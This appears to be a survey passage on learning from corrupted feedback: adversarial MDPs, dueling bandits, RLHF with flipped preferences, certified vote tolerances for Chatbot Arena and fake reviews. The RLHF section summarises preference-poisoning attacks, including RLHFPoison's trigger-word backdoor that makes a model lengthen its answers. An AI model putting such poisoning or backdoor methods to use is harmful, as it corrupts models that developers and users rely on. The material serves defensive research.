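*Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) replaces the fixed budget for false data in MDPs with the Huber model from robust statistics, in which a small fraction of the data can take any value. It modifies Q-learning, a common method for estimating the long-run value of each action in each state, to handle such data arriving in sequence. The goal is to estimate these values accurately rather than to keep regret low while learning.

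### Why false transitions are harder

An adversary may also change where an action leads. For example, bots could follow links in a way that makes a useless page appear to lead to purchases. Lykouris, Simchowitz, Slivkins and Sun began the study of MDPs with corrupted rewards and transitions in 2019. Their bounds multiply the corruption by a power of T. Lee and colleagues note that the bound for linear models is at least of order C²√T when applied to a linear bandit. In 2022, Wei, Dann and Zimmert improved the rate for finitely many states to order √T + C, ignoring factors of H, S and A. Their method does not require knowing C, and it selects among learners that assume different amounts of corruption.

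Later work separates the two kinds of corruption. *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (2026) describes a model with one budget for losses and another, C_P, for the total change in transition probabilities. It cites a 2023 result by Jin, Liu and others with regret of order √T + C_P, measured against the best policy in the corrupted process. Only the transitions need a budget in that result, because the rewards may be fully adversarial. If the transitions change by a fixed amount in every episode, C_P grows in proportion to T and the bound no longer guarantees sublinear regret.

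For example, suppose a visit has 20 steps with two actions each, and the visitor buys only if the site takes the correct action at every step. The visitor is on track until the first wrong action and off track from then on. At each step the site sees one of two states, red or blue. If red always means on track and blue always means off track, the site can detect a wrong action immediately and learn the correct sequence one step at a time.

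Suppose an adversary now tosses a coin for each step of each episode to decide whether red or blue means on track, and rearranges the transitions to match. The colours then carry no information, and the site finds out only at the end whether the whole sequence was right. It faces a bandit with 2²⁰ (about a million) arms that share no structure. Yet a simple fixed policy succeeds every time by taking the correct action at each step whatever the colour, so the site's regret compares it with a policy that never fails.

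False rewards cannot do this. If the transitions are genuine, data from one policy still help predict where other policies lead, however the rewards change. When the transitions change, the visit probabilities that describe each policy also change, and the problem no longer resembles a linear bandit.

For this reason, *Best-of-Both-Worlds for Heavy-Tailed Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes learning under fully adversarial transitions as impossible in general. More precisely, the number of episodes needed can grow exponentially with H. *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* cites a 2026 result that the best possible regret is of order √((SA)^H T), up to logarithms, if the learner competes with policies that may use the whole history of an episode. With two states, two actions and 20 steps, (SA)^H is about a trillion, so the bound is uninformative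 until the site has had about a trillion visits. Even if the learner sees all the rewards and transitions after each episode, achieving sublinear regret is still computationally hard.

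## Corrupted preference comparisons and human feedback

People often find it easier to say which of two options they prefer than to score either one. Search engines, recommendation sites and language model developers therefore collect many comparisons. When ties are not allowed, an attacker can falsify a comparison only by reporting the loser as the winner.

### Dueling bandits

In a *dueling bandit* problem, the learner chooses two arms in each round and sees only which one wins. The *Condorcet winner* is an arm that beats every other arm with probability above 1/2. The gap Δ_i of another arm i is the probability that the Condorcet winner beats it, minus 1/2. Saha and Gaillard (2022), in *Versatile Dueling Bandits*, define the regret of a round as the average gap of the two chosen arms. A round adds no regret only if the learner plays the Condorcet winner against itself, which gives the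 learner no information.

Some problems have no Condorcet winner. For example, visitors as a group may prefer restaurant A to B, B to C, and C to A. One alternative is the *Borda winner*, the arm with the highest average probability of beating the others. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (2026) considers both kinds of winner for learners that compare several arms at once.

A learner that examines every pair of arms separately needs a lot of data, since even ten arms form 45 pairs. Saha and Gaillard first analyse a simple elimination algorithm that does this, whose regret can reach order K² log T/Δ. They then reduce the K² factor to K by treating the problem as two ordinary bandits.

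### Two bandit algorithms that play each other

Ailon, Karnin and Joachims proposed this reduction, called *sparring*, in 2014. Two copies of an ordinary bandit algorithm each choose an arm. The copy whose arm loses the duel records a loss of 1, and the other records a loss of 0.

The regret of the duels is the average of the two copies' regrets. Suppose the copies choose arms i and j. One of them loses, so their losses sum to 1. Had the first copy played the Condorcet winner against j, its expected loss would have been 1/2 − Δ_j. Had the second played it against i, its expected loss would have been 1/2 − Δ_i. Together, the copies' regret is therefore

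1 − (1/2 − Δ_j) − (1/2 − Δ_i) = Δ_i + Δ_j,

which is twice the regret of the round.

Each copy faces an unusual environment, because its chance of winning depends on what the other copy plays. Suppose each restaurant has a fixed *utility* between 0 and 1, and i beats j with probability (1 + u_i − u_j)/2. With utilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2 for restaurants A, B and C, a copy's chances of winning are:

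| Other copy plays | If it plays A | If it plays B | If it plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The chances change from row to row, but A's is always 0.1 higher than B's and 0.3 higher than C's. This is a stochastically constrained adversary, which can change the arms' means but not the differences between them. Zimmert and Seldin point out that this makes UCB and Thompson sampling unsuitable for sparring. Tsallis-INF handles such environments, so sparring two copies of it gives regret of order Σ_i log T/Δ_i when the utilities are fixed and there is a single best arm, and √(KT) when the utilities are adversarial.

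Real preferences need not come from utilities, and the difference between two arms can then depend on what the other copy plays. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.6 and C with probability 0.55, while B beats C with probability 0.9. A is the Condorcet winner, but B is a much better choice than A when the other copy plays C. Saha and Gaillard showed that sparring with Tsallis-INF still works, because the proof only requires the self-bounding constraint to hold for the average of the two regrets, and the calculation above guarantees this for any Condorcet winner.

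The resulting bounds are almost identical to those for a single copy of Tsallis-INF. For a million duels among ten arms, nine of which have a gap of 0.1, pseudo-regret is at most about 6,130 if the preferences are fixed and 12,650 if an adversary chooses them. The largest possible regret with fixed preferences is 100,000.

### Flipped winners

Saha and Gaillard also let a weak adversary replace the outcomes of duels before the learner chooses its arms. Their budget C is the total change to the Condorcet winner's duels with every other arm, including duels that don't take place. With ten arms, reversing all nine of the winner's duels in one round uses 9 units. Changes to duels between two other arms don't count toward C, because the regret formula contains only the Condorcet winner's win probabilities.

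Corruption adds at most 2C to the bound on clean pseudo-regret. An earlier algorithm by Agarwal, Agarwal and Patil had a corruption term of order K²C/Δ, or 1,000C for the ten arms above. However, their bound holds with high probability, while the newer one covers only pseudo-regret.

In simulations with ten arms, Saha and Gaillard reversed each outcome with probability 0.2 or 0.4. Their algorithm had the lowest regret of the five they tested, although all five did much worse than on clean data. But random reversals are a mild form of corruption because they only shrink every gap to 60 or 20 percent of its original size.

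### Contextual duels and a strong adversary

Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, argue that a real attacker usually sees which two options the learner is comparing. Their strong adversary sees the chosen pair and the true winner, then decides whether to flip the result, and C is the number of flips. The options can change every round. Each option has d numerical features, and its reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. The probability that one option beats another is σ(z), where z is the difference between their rewards and σ is a known increasing function, such as the logistic function 1/(1 + e^−z).

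Their algorithm, RCDB, estimates the weights by maximum likelihood and gives less influence to uncertain comparisons, as CW-OFUL does with uncertain rewards. A comparison only provides information about the difference between the two descriptions, so the uncertainty is about that difference. For example, a duel between two ads that both offer a discount provides no information about the value of discounts. If only one ad offers a discount and the learner has rarely tested discounts, a flipped result could badly distort the estimate, so RCDB gives the comparison little influence. RCDB chooses the pair with the highest sum of the two estimated rewards and a bonus for the uncertainty of their difference.

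With high probability, the regret is at most of order

(d√T + dC)/κ,

ignoring logarithms, where κ is the smallest slope of σ over the possible reward differences. Di and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same order. The slope matters because if one option wins nearly every time, the results carry little information about how much better it is. For the logistic function with rewards between −B and B, 1/κ is about 9.5 for B = 1 and 405 for B = 3.

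A second algorithm, for the logistic function only, estimates the slope separately for each comparison. Once the learner mostly compares good options with each other, their rewards are close and the slope is near its maximum of 1/4. Using these separate estimates removes the factor 1/κ from the √T term. The factor remains in the corruption term because a strong adversary can wait for comparisons where the slope is small. The new bound also has a large term that does not grow with T. For d = 20, ignoring constants, the new bound becomes smaller than RCDB's clean bound after about 55,000 comparisons if B = 1, but only after about 5.5 billion if B = 3.

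If C is unknown, RCDB, like CW-OFUL, has a useful guarantee only up to about √T flips, or 1,000 in a million comparisons.

*Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays* (Oh, 2026) allows feedback to arrive late and some information about an option to appear only after the learner has chosen it. The regret is of order d(√T + C + D), where D measures the delays. *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback* (2024) analyses a gradient method for continuous sets of options, with a parameter α of at most 1/4 that makes it robust to corruption. On some problems, the method's regret is at least of order T^(1−α) even without corruption. Ignoring constants, this is at least 31,600 for a million rounds, compared with 1,000 for √T.

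### Training language models on comparisons

After training a language model to predict text, developers show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), they use these choices to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. A common alternative, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and trains the language model to make preferred answers more likely than rejected ones. In contextual dueling bandit terms, the prompt is the context, the possible answers are the arms, and the person's choice is the result of the duel.

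The bandit results do not apply directly when developers collect all the comparisons before training, which researchers call the *offline* setting. The learner cannot choose which answers to compare, and the goal is a good final model rather than low regret during learning. *RLHFPoison* (Wang, 2023) studies dishonest annotators who reverse some of the preferences in such a dataset. The attack made the trained model write longer answers, which increases computing costs, without harming its measured safety. In another version, the model wrote longer answers only when a prompt contained a trigger word.

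Defences for fixed datasets usually assume a limit on the share of false comparisons. Mandal, Nika and colleagues (2025), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, assume that an attacker has altered a fraction ε of the pairs, and give algorithms that provably find a near-optimal policy from the rest. Research continues on attacks on fixed datasets, such as Yang, Xu and Lai's *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), and on defences, such as *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026).

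In the *online* setting, people compare answers while the model is still learning, so its current behaviour determines which comparisons it receives next. A false preference can make the model produce more answers of one kind and fewer of another, which may leave it with too little genuine feedback to correct the mistake. A fixed share of false comparisons is also harder to tolerate in terms of regret. If 1 percent of a million comparisons are false, C is 10,000, ten times what RCDB can withstand when C is unknown.

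### Online training with false preferences

Theoretical results for online RLHF resemble those for bandits with strong adversaries. Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF*, prove that an attacker can make an online RLHF algorithm learn an inferior policy of the attacker's choice at a small total cost. They also give a defence that withstands any attacker whose total cost stays within a budget.

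*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) shows, through a direct link to bandits, that a learner can have unnecessarily high regret if it weights all feedback equally. Suppose people always compare the model's answer with the same reference answer, and the probability that they prefer the model's answer is 1/2 plus the difference in reward. Each comparison is then a noisy measurement of the answer's reward, shifted by a constant. Any corrupted linear contextual bandit with small enough rewards can therefore be written as a one-step RLHF problem, so unweighted learning has the same weaknesses in RLHF.

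In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Ni and Lai (2026) consider a learner that must avoid rare but very bad outcomes. It maximizes the average reward over the worst share q of episodes rather than over all episodes. After each episode, a person compares what happened with a fixed reference, and a strong adversary may flip up to C of these comparisons. The learner gets only one comparison per episode, so it cannot detect flips by asking the same question again.

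Their algorithm uses the same kind of weights as RCDB. Apart from smaller terms, its regret over T episodes with known transition probabilities is of order

(d/κ)√(T/q) + dC/(κq).

If only the worst fifth of episodes count, q is 0.2. The first term is then about 2.2 times as large as for the ordinary average, and the corruption term is five times as large. The corruption term grows this much because a flip can distort the estimated reward of the episodes that determine the objective, and each of those episodes can count for up to 1/q times its usual weight.

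Ni and Lai tested the algorithm on a small artificial problem with nine possible policies and four outcomes. The adversary flipped 20 comparisons in 6,000 episodes, or 0.33 percent, using four strategies. The table gives the range of regrets across the strategies, with each regret averaged over ten trials.

| Method | Regret, known transitions | Regret, unknown transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Robust, with uncertainty weights | 2,603–2,700 | 3,559–3,630 |
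| Robust, all comparisons weighted equally | 5,367–5,505 | 5,943–6,026 |

With known transitions, weighting roughly halved the regret compared with an unweighted method that also allowed for corruption. A third method, which assumed that all feedback was genuine, sometimes had lower regret than either because it did not do the extra exploration that guards against false comparisons. The experiment therefore does not show that allowing for corruption reduces regret over 6,000 episodes. However, with known transitions, the third method's confidence intervals failed in two of ten trials with 60 flips and in all ten with 80.

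### How many false votes can a leaderboard withstand?

People's comparisons also determine public rankings of language models. On Chatbot Arena, users enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one or a tie. *Certified Corruption Budgets* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) cites a 2025 simulation in which 381 rigged votes moved a low-ranked model up four places. The paper proposes publishing a *corruption tolerance* with every claim that one model is better than another. A tolerance of 500, for example, means that either the claim is true or more than 500 of the votes on that pair were false. The platform sets a limit, such as 5 percent, on the probability that at least one of the tolerances it ever publishes for that claim is wrong.

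The method treats each vote as the outcome of a bet that model A is better than model B. A gambler starts with 1 unit. With a bet size of 0.2, each win for A multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.1, each loss multiplies it by 0.9, and a tie leaves it unchanged. If A is no better than B and all votes are genuine, the gambler has no advantage, so the probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. Wealth above 20 is therefore evidence that A is better.

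False votes can produce the same evidence. If an attacker adds 32 votes for A at the start, the wealth rises from 1 to about 21. But each added vote can multiply the wealth by at most 1.1, so the platform can calculate how many of them the evidence could absorb:

tolerance = log(wealth/20) / log 1.1, rounded down.

Suppose A wins 600 of 1,000 votes. The log wealth is then 600 log 1.1 + 400 log 0.9 ≈ 15.04. Subtracting log 20 leaves 12.05, and dividing by log 1.1 gives a tolerance of 126 forged votes.

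An attacker who can change existing votes is more dangerous. Turning a loss into a win replaces a factor of 0.9 with 1.1, so the platform must divide by log(1.1/0.9) instead, which reduces the tolerance to 60 changed votes. Khosravi and Huo simulated two equally good models with 5,000 votes. Without this adjustment, changing the first 20 losses to wins produced a false certificate in 94 percent of runs, compared with at most 5 percent for the adjusted version.

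In practice, they combine 14 bet sizes, because large bets reach a positive tolerance sooner and small ones give a higher tolerance in the long run. If there are no ties and A wins 60 percent of the votes, the tolerance eventually grows by almost 0.2 forged votes or 0.1 changed votes per new vote. They prove that no valid method's tolerance can grow substantially faster. The guarantee holds for any attacker, including one who watches every published tolerance and adds all the false votes at once.

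### The Arena results

Khosravi and Huo applied the method to 1.8 million Arena votes cast on 129 models between April 2023 and August 2024. The table shows four claims, each considered separately. The average outcome counts a win as 1 and a tie as 0.5.

| Claim | Votes | Average outcome | Forged votes withstood | Changed votes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B beats Llama 3 8B | 14,858 | 0.577 | 2,056 | 1,009 |
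| Claude 3 Opus beats Llama 3 70B | 11,971 | 0.554 | 1,053 | 517 |
| Claude 3 Opus beats GPT-4 (January 2024 preview) | 7,190 | 0.515 | 11 | 5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) beats Claude 3 Opus | 6,470 | 0.505 | not certified | not certified |

The first tolerance is close to the largest possible. Llama 3 70B had 2,287 more wins than losses, so if 2,287 of its wins were forged, the genuine votes would be evenly split.

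The tolerances in the table apply to the rather weak claim that the first model had an advantage at some point. A second version certifies that a model has been better on average so far, but it lowers the first tolerance to 1,940 forged votes and no longer certifies Claude 3 Opus over GPT-4.

Certifying a whole leaderboard is harder, because among thousands of claims some will look convincing by chance. Over the last 120 days of votes, GPT-4o's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet withstood 53 forged votes when tested alone, but the method did not certify that lead when it tested all 16,512 ordered pairs of models together. The method certified 613 of the 16,512 pairs, of which 3,926 had any votes in that period.

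Khosravi and Huo tested existing methods on three close pairs of models by adding 400 forged votes for the slightly worse model at a random point. A standard confidence interval, recalculated every 50 votes, certified the wrong order in nearly every replay. The matching certificate did so in at most 2.2 percent of replays at every number of forged votes they tried.

An attacker can still remove a true certificate by adding votes for the other side. For the two Llama models, this takes 1,986 false votes, about as many as the tolerance.

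### Certifying a ranking and limiting regret

A regret bound limits how much a learner loses by choosing badly, but it grows with a corruption budget that nobody observes. A corruption tolerance does not limit losses, but the platform can calculate it from the votes alone. Because it does not estimate how many votes are false, readers have to judge whether an attacker could have produced enough false votes to reach the tolerance.

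If two models are almost equally good, a learner loses little by choosing the worse one, so its regret can stay low even if it never identifies the better one. A leaderboard, however, has to rank one above the other, and a few dozen false votes can reverse the order when models are this close.

The two goals also require different data. Suppose one of two arms wins 60 percent of their duels. A learner with logarithmic regret compares them about log T/Δ² times, or 1,380 times in a million rounds, ignoring constants. At 0.2 forged votes per comparison, it cannot tolerate many more than 276 forged votes. A platform that compared the two arms in every round could tolerate nearly 200,000, but half of its users' answers would come from the worse option.

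## Whether the guarantees hold for feedback from real users

The theorems on corrupted bandits suggest a reassuring argument about systems that learn from their users. Some of the feedback is false, but the learner's regret grows only with the amount of false feedback, so the system learns safely. Lykouris and colleagues provide the starting point, because they treat click fraud and fake reviews as a small disturbance in mostly random input. They do not claim that the outcome is safe. That conclusion needs four assumptions:

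1. The total amount of false feedback is small compared with the number of rounds.
2. Genuine feedback follows a fixed pattern.
3. Each false report does its damage only once.
4. A learner with low regret is safe.

### When a fixed share of the feedback is false

On a busy site, the amount of fraud probably grows with the number of visitors. If a share ε of the feedback is false and each false report can change a reward by 1, the corruption budget is C = εT. Every bound on clean regret contains a term of at least order C, so the bounds grow linearly in T.

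The table shows Tsallis-INF's clean regret bound per round, with constants dropped. There are ten arms, and nine of them have a gap of 0.1, so a learner that never plays the best arm loses 0.1 per round.

| False share ε | C in a million rounds | Regret per round, T = 1 million | Regret per round, T = 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0012 | 0.00002 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.0022 | 0.0010 |
| 5% | 50,000 | 0.051 | 0.050 |

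Without corruption, the regret per round shrinks towards zero, but with corruption the bound levels off at about ε, however long the learner runs. If ε is 0.1 percent, the bound is a loss of about 0.001 per visitor, which many sites could accept. If ε is 5 percent, the bound is half the greatest possible loss, and the factor of 2 that the proof puts in front of C doubles it, so it guarantees nothing. BARBAR tolerates even less corruption. Gupta and colleagues give a limit on C of about √(T/K), which with ten arms is 0.03 percent of a million rounds but only 0.003 percent of a hundred million.

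These bounds allow the adversary to choose when to strike. As an earlier section showed, false reports do much less damage if they arrive at random times. Suppose bots make up a share ε of the visitors, independently in each round. At worst, they never click on the better ad and always click on the worse one. The apparent gap between the two ads is then

(1 − ε)Δ − ε,

which is positive if Δ is greater than ε/(1 − ε). In that case the better ad still leads in every round, so Tsallis-INF's logarithmic bound applies with the smaller gap. It makes no difference that a bot sees the ad before it reacts, because it cannot choose the rounds in which it appears.

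For the ads with click rates of 0.6 and 0.4, a bot share of 5 percent reduces the gap from 0.2 to 0.14. Over a million visitors, Tsallis-INF's bound on clean regret rises from 406 to about 790. The bound that treats the same 50,000 false reports as a corruption budget is more than 100,000.

If the gap is smaller than ε/(1 − ε), the bots can make both ads look the same, and a learner can't tell them apart no matter how much data it has. Click rates are often low, so the gap can easily be this small. Two ads with click rates of 2 and 1.5 percent have a gap of 0.005. A learner can tell them apart if 0.1 percent of the visitors are bots, but not if 5 percent are.

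### Estimates that resist extreme values

Some feedback, such as the amount a customer spends, has no natural upper limit, so a single false report can badly distort an average. *CRIMED* (Agrawal, Mathieu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three arms whose true means are 0.8, 0.9 and 1. If 1 percent of the reports on the third arm are −20, its average drops to 0.79 and it looks like the worst of the three, although its median hardly changes.

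Several algorithms therefore replace the average in UCB with a more robust estimate. *Corruption-Tolerant Bandit Learning* (Kapoor, Patel and Kar, 2019) uses the median and proves a bound on clean regret for normally distributed rewards. *Bandits Corrupted by Nature* (Basu and Maillard, 2022) uses Huber's estimator, which limits the influence of extreme values, and comes close to the best possible regret for heavy-tailed rewards.

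Agrawal and colleagues found the exact condition for logarithmic regret when rewards are normally distributed with a known variance and each report is false with probability ε. Measured in standard deviations, the gap must exceed

2Φ⁻¹(1 / (2(1 − ε))),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a point on the standard normal curve. This is about 0.0025 for ε = 0.1 percent and 0.13 for ε = 5 percent. Below this threshold, an attacker can add false values wherever one arm's curve is lower than the other's until the two observed distributions are identical. Above it, CRIMED, which compares medians, achieves the best possible regret in the long run for any ε below one half.

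CRIMED requires a known ε. Agrawal and colleagues prove that nobody can construct a valid confidence interval for the true mean without an upper limit on ε. A site that assumes ε is 1 percent when it is actually 10 percent has no guarantee. For learners that choose ranked lists, *Online Learning to Rank under Corruption* (2025) instead combines a median-based estimate with a procedure that adapts to an unknown level of corruption.

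Medians do not help with clicks. If fewer than half of the visitors click on each ad, every ad has a median of 0. A false click looks like a genuine one, so there is no extreme value to remove.

In *What You See May Not Be What You Get*, Niss and Tewari assume that at most a share ε of each arm's reports is false. A strong adversary can then lower the best arm's average by ε and raise another's by ε, so the gap between their true averages must exceed 2ε. Their version of UCB discards a fixed share of the highest and lowest rewards before averaging. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a gap of 0.2, its regret is of order √(KT log T) if at most about 1.2 percent of the reports are false. The gap equals 2ε when ε is 10 percent. For larger shares, they give a bound with a term that is linear in T.

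In contextual problems, a condition on the smallest gap is hard to meet because some visitors will have two options that are almost equally good. *Online and Distribution-Free Robustness* (2020) states that regret of at least order ε²σ²T is unavoidable in its contextual setting, where σ measures the noise. This bound is linear in T, but it is 2,500 times smaller when ε is 0.1 percent than when ε is 5 percent.

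All the algorithms in this group depend on false reports being spread out. Niss and Tewari simulated 1,000 rounds with five arms and ratings from 0 to 10, where the best arm averaged 9 and the others 8. When they falsified 5 or 10 percent of the ratings at random times, the robust versions of UCB were only slightly affected and did better than Tsallis-INF. When they put all the false ratings at the start, every algorithm they tested did poorly, although Tsallis-INF and EXP3++ recovered somewhat. They left out BARBAR because its first epoch would have lasted the whole run.

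### How much feedback is false in practice

The UK Department for Business and Trade's *Fake online reviews research* (2023) estimates that 11 to 15 percent of reviews in three common product categories are fake. Alma Economics trained a model on known fakes that sellers had bought through private Facebook groups, then applied it to 2.1 million reviews from nine popular shopping sites. The estimate depends on how well the model detects other kinds of fakes.

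Inattentive people can produce similar rates without intending to deceive. Niss and Tewari cite research that puts careless survey responses at 1 to 30 percent, most often 8 to 12 percent, and concludes that these responses are generally not a random sample. In *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations* (Leqi, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), an experiment with comics, 44 of 360 paid participants, or 12 percent, failed the attention checks. The share of fake clicks on ads may be quite different.

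Shares of this size can hide large differences in quality. On a scale from one to five stars, the condition Δ > ε/(1 − ε) requires two products to differ by about 0.5 stars if 11 percent of the reviews are fake, and by about 0.7 stars if 15 percent are. These figures assume the worst case, in which every fake review of the better product gives it one star and every fake review of the worse product gives it five.

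Fake praise alone has much less effect. If a product has a genuine average of 4.0 and 15 percent of its reviews are fake five-star ones, its average rises only to 4.15, which is still below a product with a genuine average of 4.3. The same share of fake one-star reviews would lower the better product's average to about 3.8.

A platform can also remove many fake reviews before the learner sees them. In the British study, links between products that share reviewers predicted fake reviews better than the review text did, which fits evidence that a small pool of people writes most of them. If 13 percent of reviews are fake and a filter removes 90 percent of those, about 1.5 percent of the remaining reviews are fake. The smallest difference a learner can detect is then about 0.06 stars in the worst case. Bandit models mostly leave out this kind of evidence because they represent each reward as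 a number, with no information about who gave it.

### When genuine users change their minds

Lykouris and colleagues describe the stochastic model as one for options that "do not react to the learner", but people react to what a system shows them, sometimes within minutes.

Leqi and colleagues showed each participant 50 comics from five genres and asked for a rating from 1 to 9 after each one. One group of 40 people saw the genres in rotation, and another group of 38 saw the same comics in blocks of ten per genre. If tastes were fixed, the average ratings should have been about the same in both groups. For liberal political comics, the average was 0.57 points higher in the rotation group, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.30 to 0.84. Ratings also differed significantly for two other genres.

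People who did not read comics daily rated every genre higher in rotation, by as much as 1.5 points, while daily readers rated every genre higher in blocks. The session took less than half an hour. The subgroups had only 16 to 23 people each, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain, but the overall result is hard to reconcile with fixed reward distributions.

If a site treated such shifts as corruption, the total would quickly exceed any realistic corruption budget. A shift of 0.57 on a scale with a range of 8 amounts to about 0.07 of corruption per round, or 70,000 over a million rounds, even if every rating is honest.

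The guarantees of best-of-both-worlds algorithms such as Tsallis-INF partly cover feedback from real users, because they allow rewards to change. However, they compare the learner with the best single arm, which may be a poor standard when users want variety.

Suppose a visitor's enjoyment of an article is 0.8 if its topic differs from the last article's and 0.4 if it is the same. A site that picks between two topics at random earns 0.6 per visit on average. In each round, one topic would give 0.8 and the other 0.4, and each is equally often the better one, so both topics also average 0.6 and the site's pseudo-regret is zero. Alternating the topics would earn 0.8 per visit, or 200,000 more over a million visits. This loss occurs without any false feedback and does not show up in a regret bound.

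Learning is even harder when users' tastes change and some reports are false, since the attacks of Yang and colleagues defeat ordinary adversarial algorithms. The algorithm of Di and Gu handles both problems in the linear case if it is given the corruption budget, but its regret guarantee is also only relative to the best fixed arm.

False feedback can also change genuine feedback. In an online experiment for the Department for Business and Trade, 4,900 people each chose one of three similar products. Well-written fake reviews made them 3.1 percent more likely to choose the reviewed product, or 9.2 percent if it cost more than £80, while badly written fakes made them 5.3 percent less likely. They did not spend their own money, so the effects on real purchases may differ. But if the effects are similar, a learner that ignores reviews and counts only purchases is not fully protected. Fake reviews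 would change what real customers buy, and a corruption budget based on fake reports would not count those purchases.

Leqi and colleagues also let four ordinary bandit algorithms choose comics for people, but none was designed to resist corruption. There is no known field test of a corruption-robust bandit with real users. In 2019, Niss and Tewari listed such a test as future work. The evidence that robust algorithms would protect a live system therefore comes from theorems, simulations and replays of recorded data.

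### When several learners share feedback

Chains of shops, fleets of devices and recommendation systems often pool their data, so a false report on one site may also reach others. The usual theorems for a single learner do not cover this case.

Shi (2026), in *Communication-Corruption Coupling and Verification in Cooperative Multi-Objective Bandits*, studies N learners that choose among the same K arms. An adversary has one budget Γ for all their observations. Shi compares three ways of sharing:

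- **Raw observations.** Every learner receives every reward and adds it to its own data. The bound on the team's total regret is of order √(KNT) + NΓ.
- **Totals.** The learners add up their counts and sums, and all use the same combined average. The bound is √(KNT) + Γ.
- **Recommendations.** Each learner announces only which arm it prefers. The corruption term is again Γ, but coordination adds some regret even when all the data are genuine.

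With 20 learners and a budget of 1,000, the corruption term is 20,000 if the learners share raw observations and 1,000 if they share totals. Shi attributes the difference to how many estimates include each false reward.

This explanation has a serious weakness. If every learner adds each raw observation to its data once, its average equals the one it would compute from the shared totals, so the form of the message alone cannot multiply the damage. Shi also gives a lower bound of order NΓ for raw sharing, but the attack in the proof can require an expected corruption of up to NΓ/8, which exceeds the budget when N is greater than 8. In simulations with 5, 10 and 20 learners, regret rose faster with the budget under raw sharing. This may be because the algorithm then widens its confidence intervals by an amount proportional to NΓ, and so explores more.

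A simple calculation suggests that sharing reports spreads the damage without increasing it. Suppose ten sites each have 1,000 reports about a product, and an attacker falsifies 100 reports at one site. Without sharing, that site's average can be wrong by up to 0.1, and the other nine are unaffected. With sharing, all ten averages can be wrong by up to 0.01. The errors total at most 0.1 in both cases, but an error of 0.01 is much less likely to change which product looks best.

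The damage can multiply if learners count the same report more than once. If sites pass on the reports they receive and treat copies as new evidence, 1,000 reports may be counted as 10,000, making the confidence intervals about a third as wide as they should be. If false reports are also passed on more often than genuine ones, their share of the data rises. Shi's factor of N is a useful warning about such systems, even though the proof does not establish it for learners that count each report once.

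Recommendation systems also share data by using one person's ratings to predict what similar people will like. A fake account can then affect everyone the system considers similar to it. *Towards More Efficient, Robust, Instance-adaptive, and Generalizable Sequential Decision making* (2025) points out that the main robust bandit algorithms handle a single user. They do not learn from relations among users who may be corrupted, or try to detect the corrupted ones.

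Shi's proposal for heavy corruption is more convincing. If the team can verify observations, about K log(KNT)/Δ² are enough to identify the best arm, ignoring constants and the effect of combining several objectives. All the learners then play that arm, and their regret no longer depends on Γ, even if every other report is false. For a single learner with ten arms, gaps of 0.1 and a million rounds, this comes to very roughly 15,000 verified reports, or 1.5 percent of the total. A shop could contact buyers to check their reviews, for example. The method requires the verified reports to be genuine and the best arm to stay the same.

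### What low regret leaves out

Regret measures only the reward the learner receives. If the reward is a click, an ad for a fraudulent product may have the highest click rate, and a learner with low regret will then show it to nearly everyone.

Even ratings may not capture what people want from a system. In the comics experiment, participants whose comics UCB chose gave an average total rating of 324, compared with 308 for ε-greedy. But 75 percent of the UCB group said afterwards that the recommendations had captured their preferences well, compared with 80 percent of the ε-greedy group. Each group had only about 40 people, and Leqi and colleagues call this part of the study exploratory.

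Suppose instead that the fraudulent ad has a lower click rate than the best ad, with a gap of 0.2. A learner with logarithmic regret still shows it about log T/Δ² ≈ 345 times in a million visits, ignoring constants. This adds only 69 to the regret, but it exposes 345 people to fraud. An adversary with a budget of 1,000 could make the two ads look alike for 5,000 rounds, which would add about 2,500 showings but only 500 to the regret.

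Including the harm in the reward works if the harm is common and visible, but rare harm creates only a small gap in mean reward. Suppose two medical information pages satisfy every reader, except that one page gives dangerous advice to one reader in a thousand. If the reward is 0 for that reader and 1 for everyone else, the gap is 0.001. An adversary can hide this gap by falsely reporting the safe page as dangerous once in every thousand visits.

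The learner may then settle on the dangerous page. If it shows that page to all of a million readers, its regret is 1,000, which is less than √(KT) ≈ 1,414, so it meets the worst-case standard for a good bandit algorithm even though a thousand people have received dangerous advice. If the site keeps the page permanently, the harm keeps growing. Best-arm identification, which measures the chance of a wrong final choice, is a better model for such decisions, but it needs far more data when the gap is this small.

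Total regret can also stay low when a small group is harmed. *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* (2026) constructs an attack that causes persistent unfairness without changing the order of the regret bound. For example, if an attack affects one visitor in 10,000 and each affected visitor loses 0.2, the total loss over a million visitors is only 20, even though the affected visitors may get the wrong option every time.

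A site can require the learner to stay within a separate limit on harm, such as a maximum rate of complaints, but a regret bound does not show that it will. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) notes that earlier work on corrupted bandits, including that of Lykouris and colleagues, relates regret to the amount of corruption without addressing such constraints. The site therefore also needs a guarantee on how far the learner can exceed the limit when some reports of harm are false.
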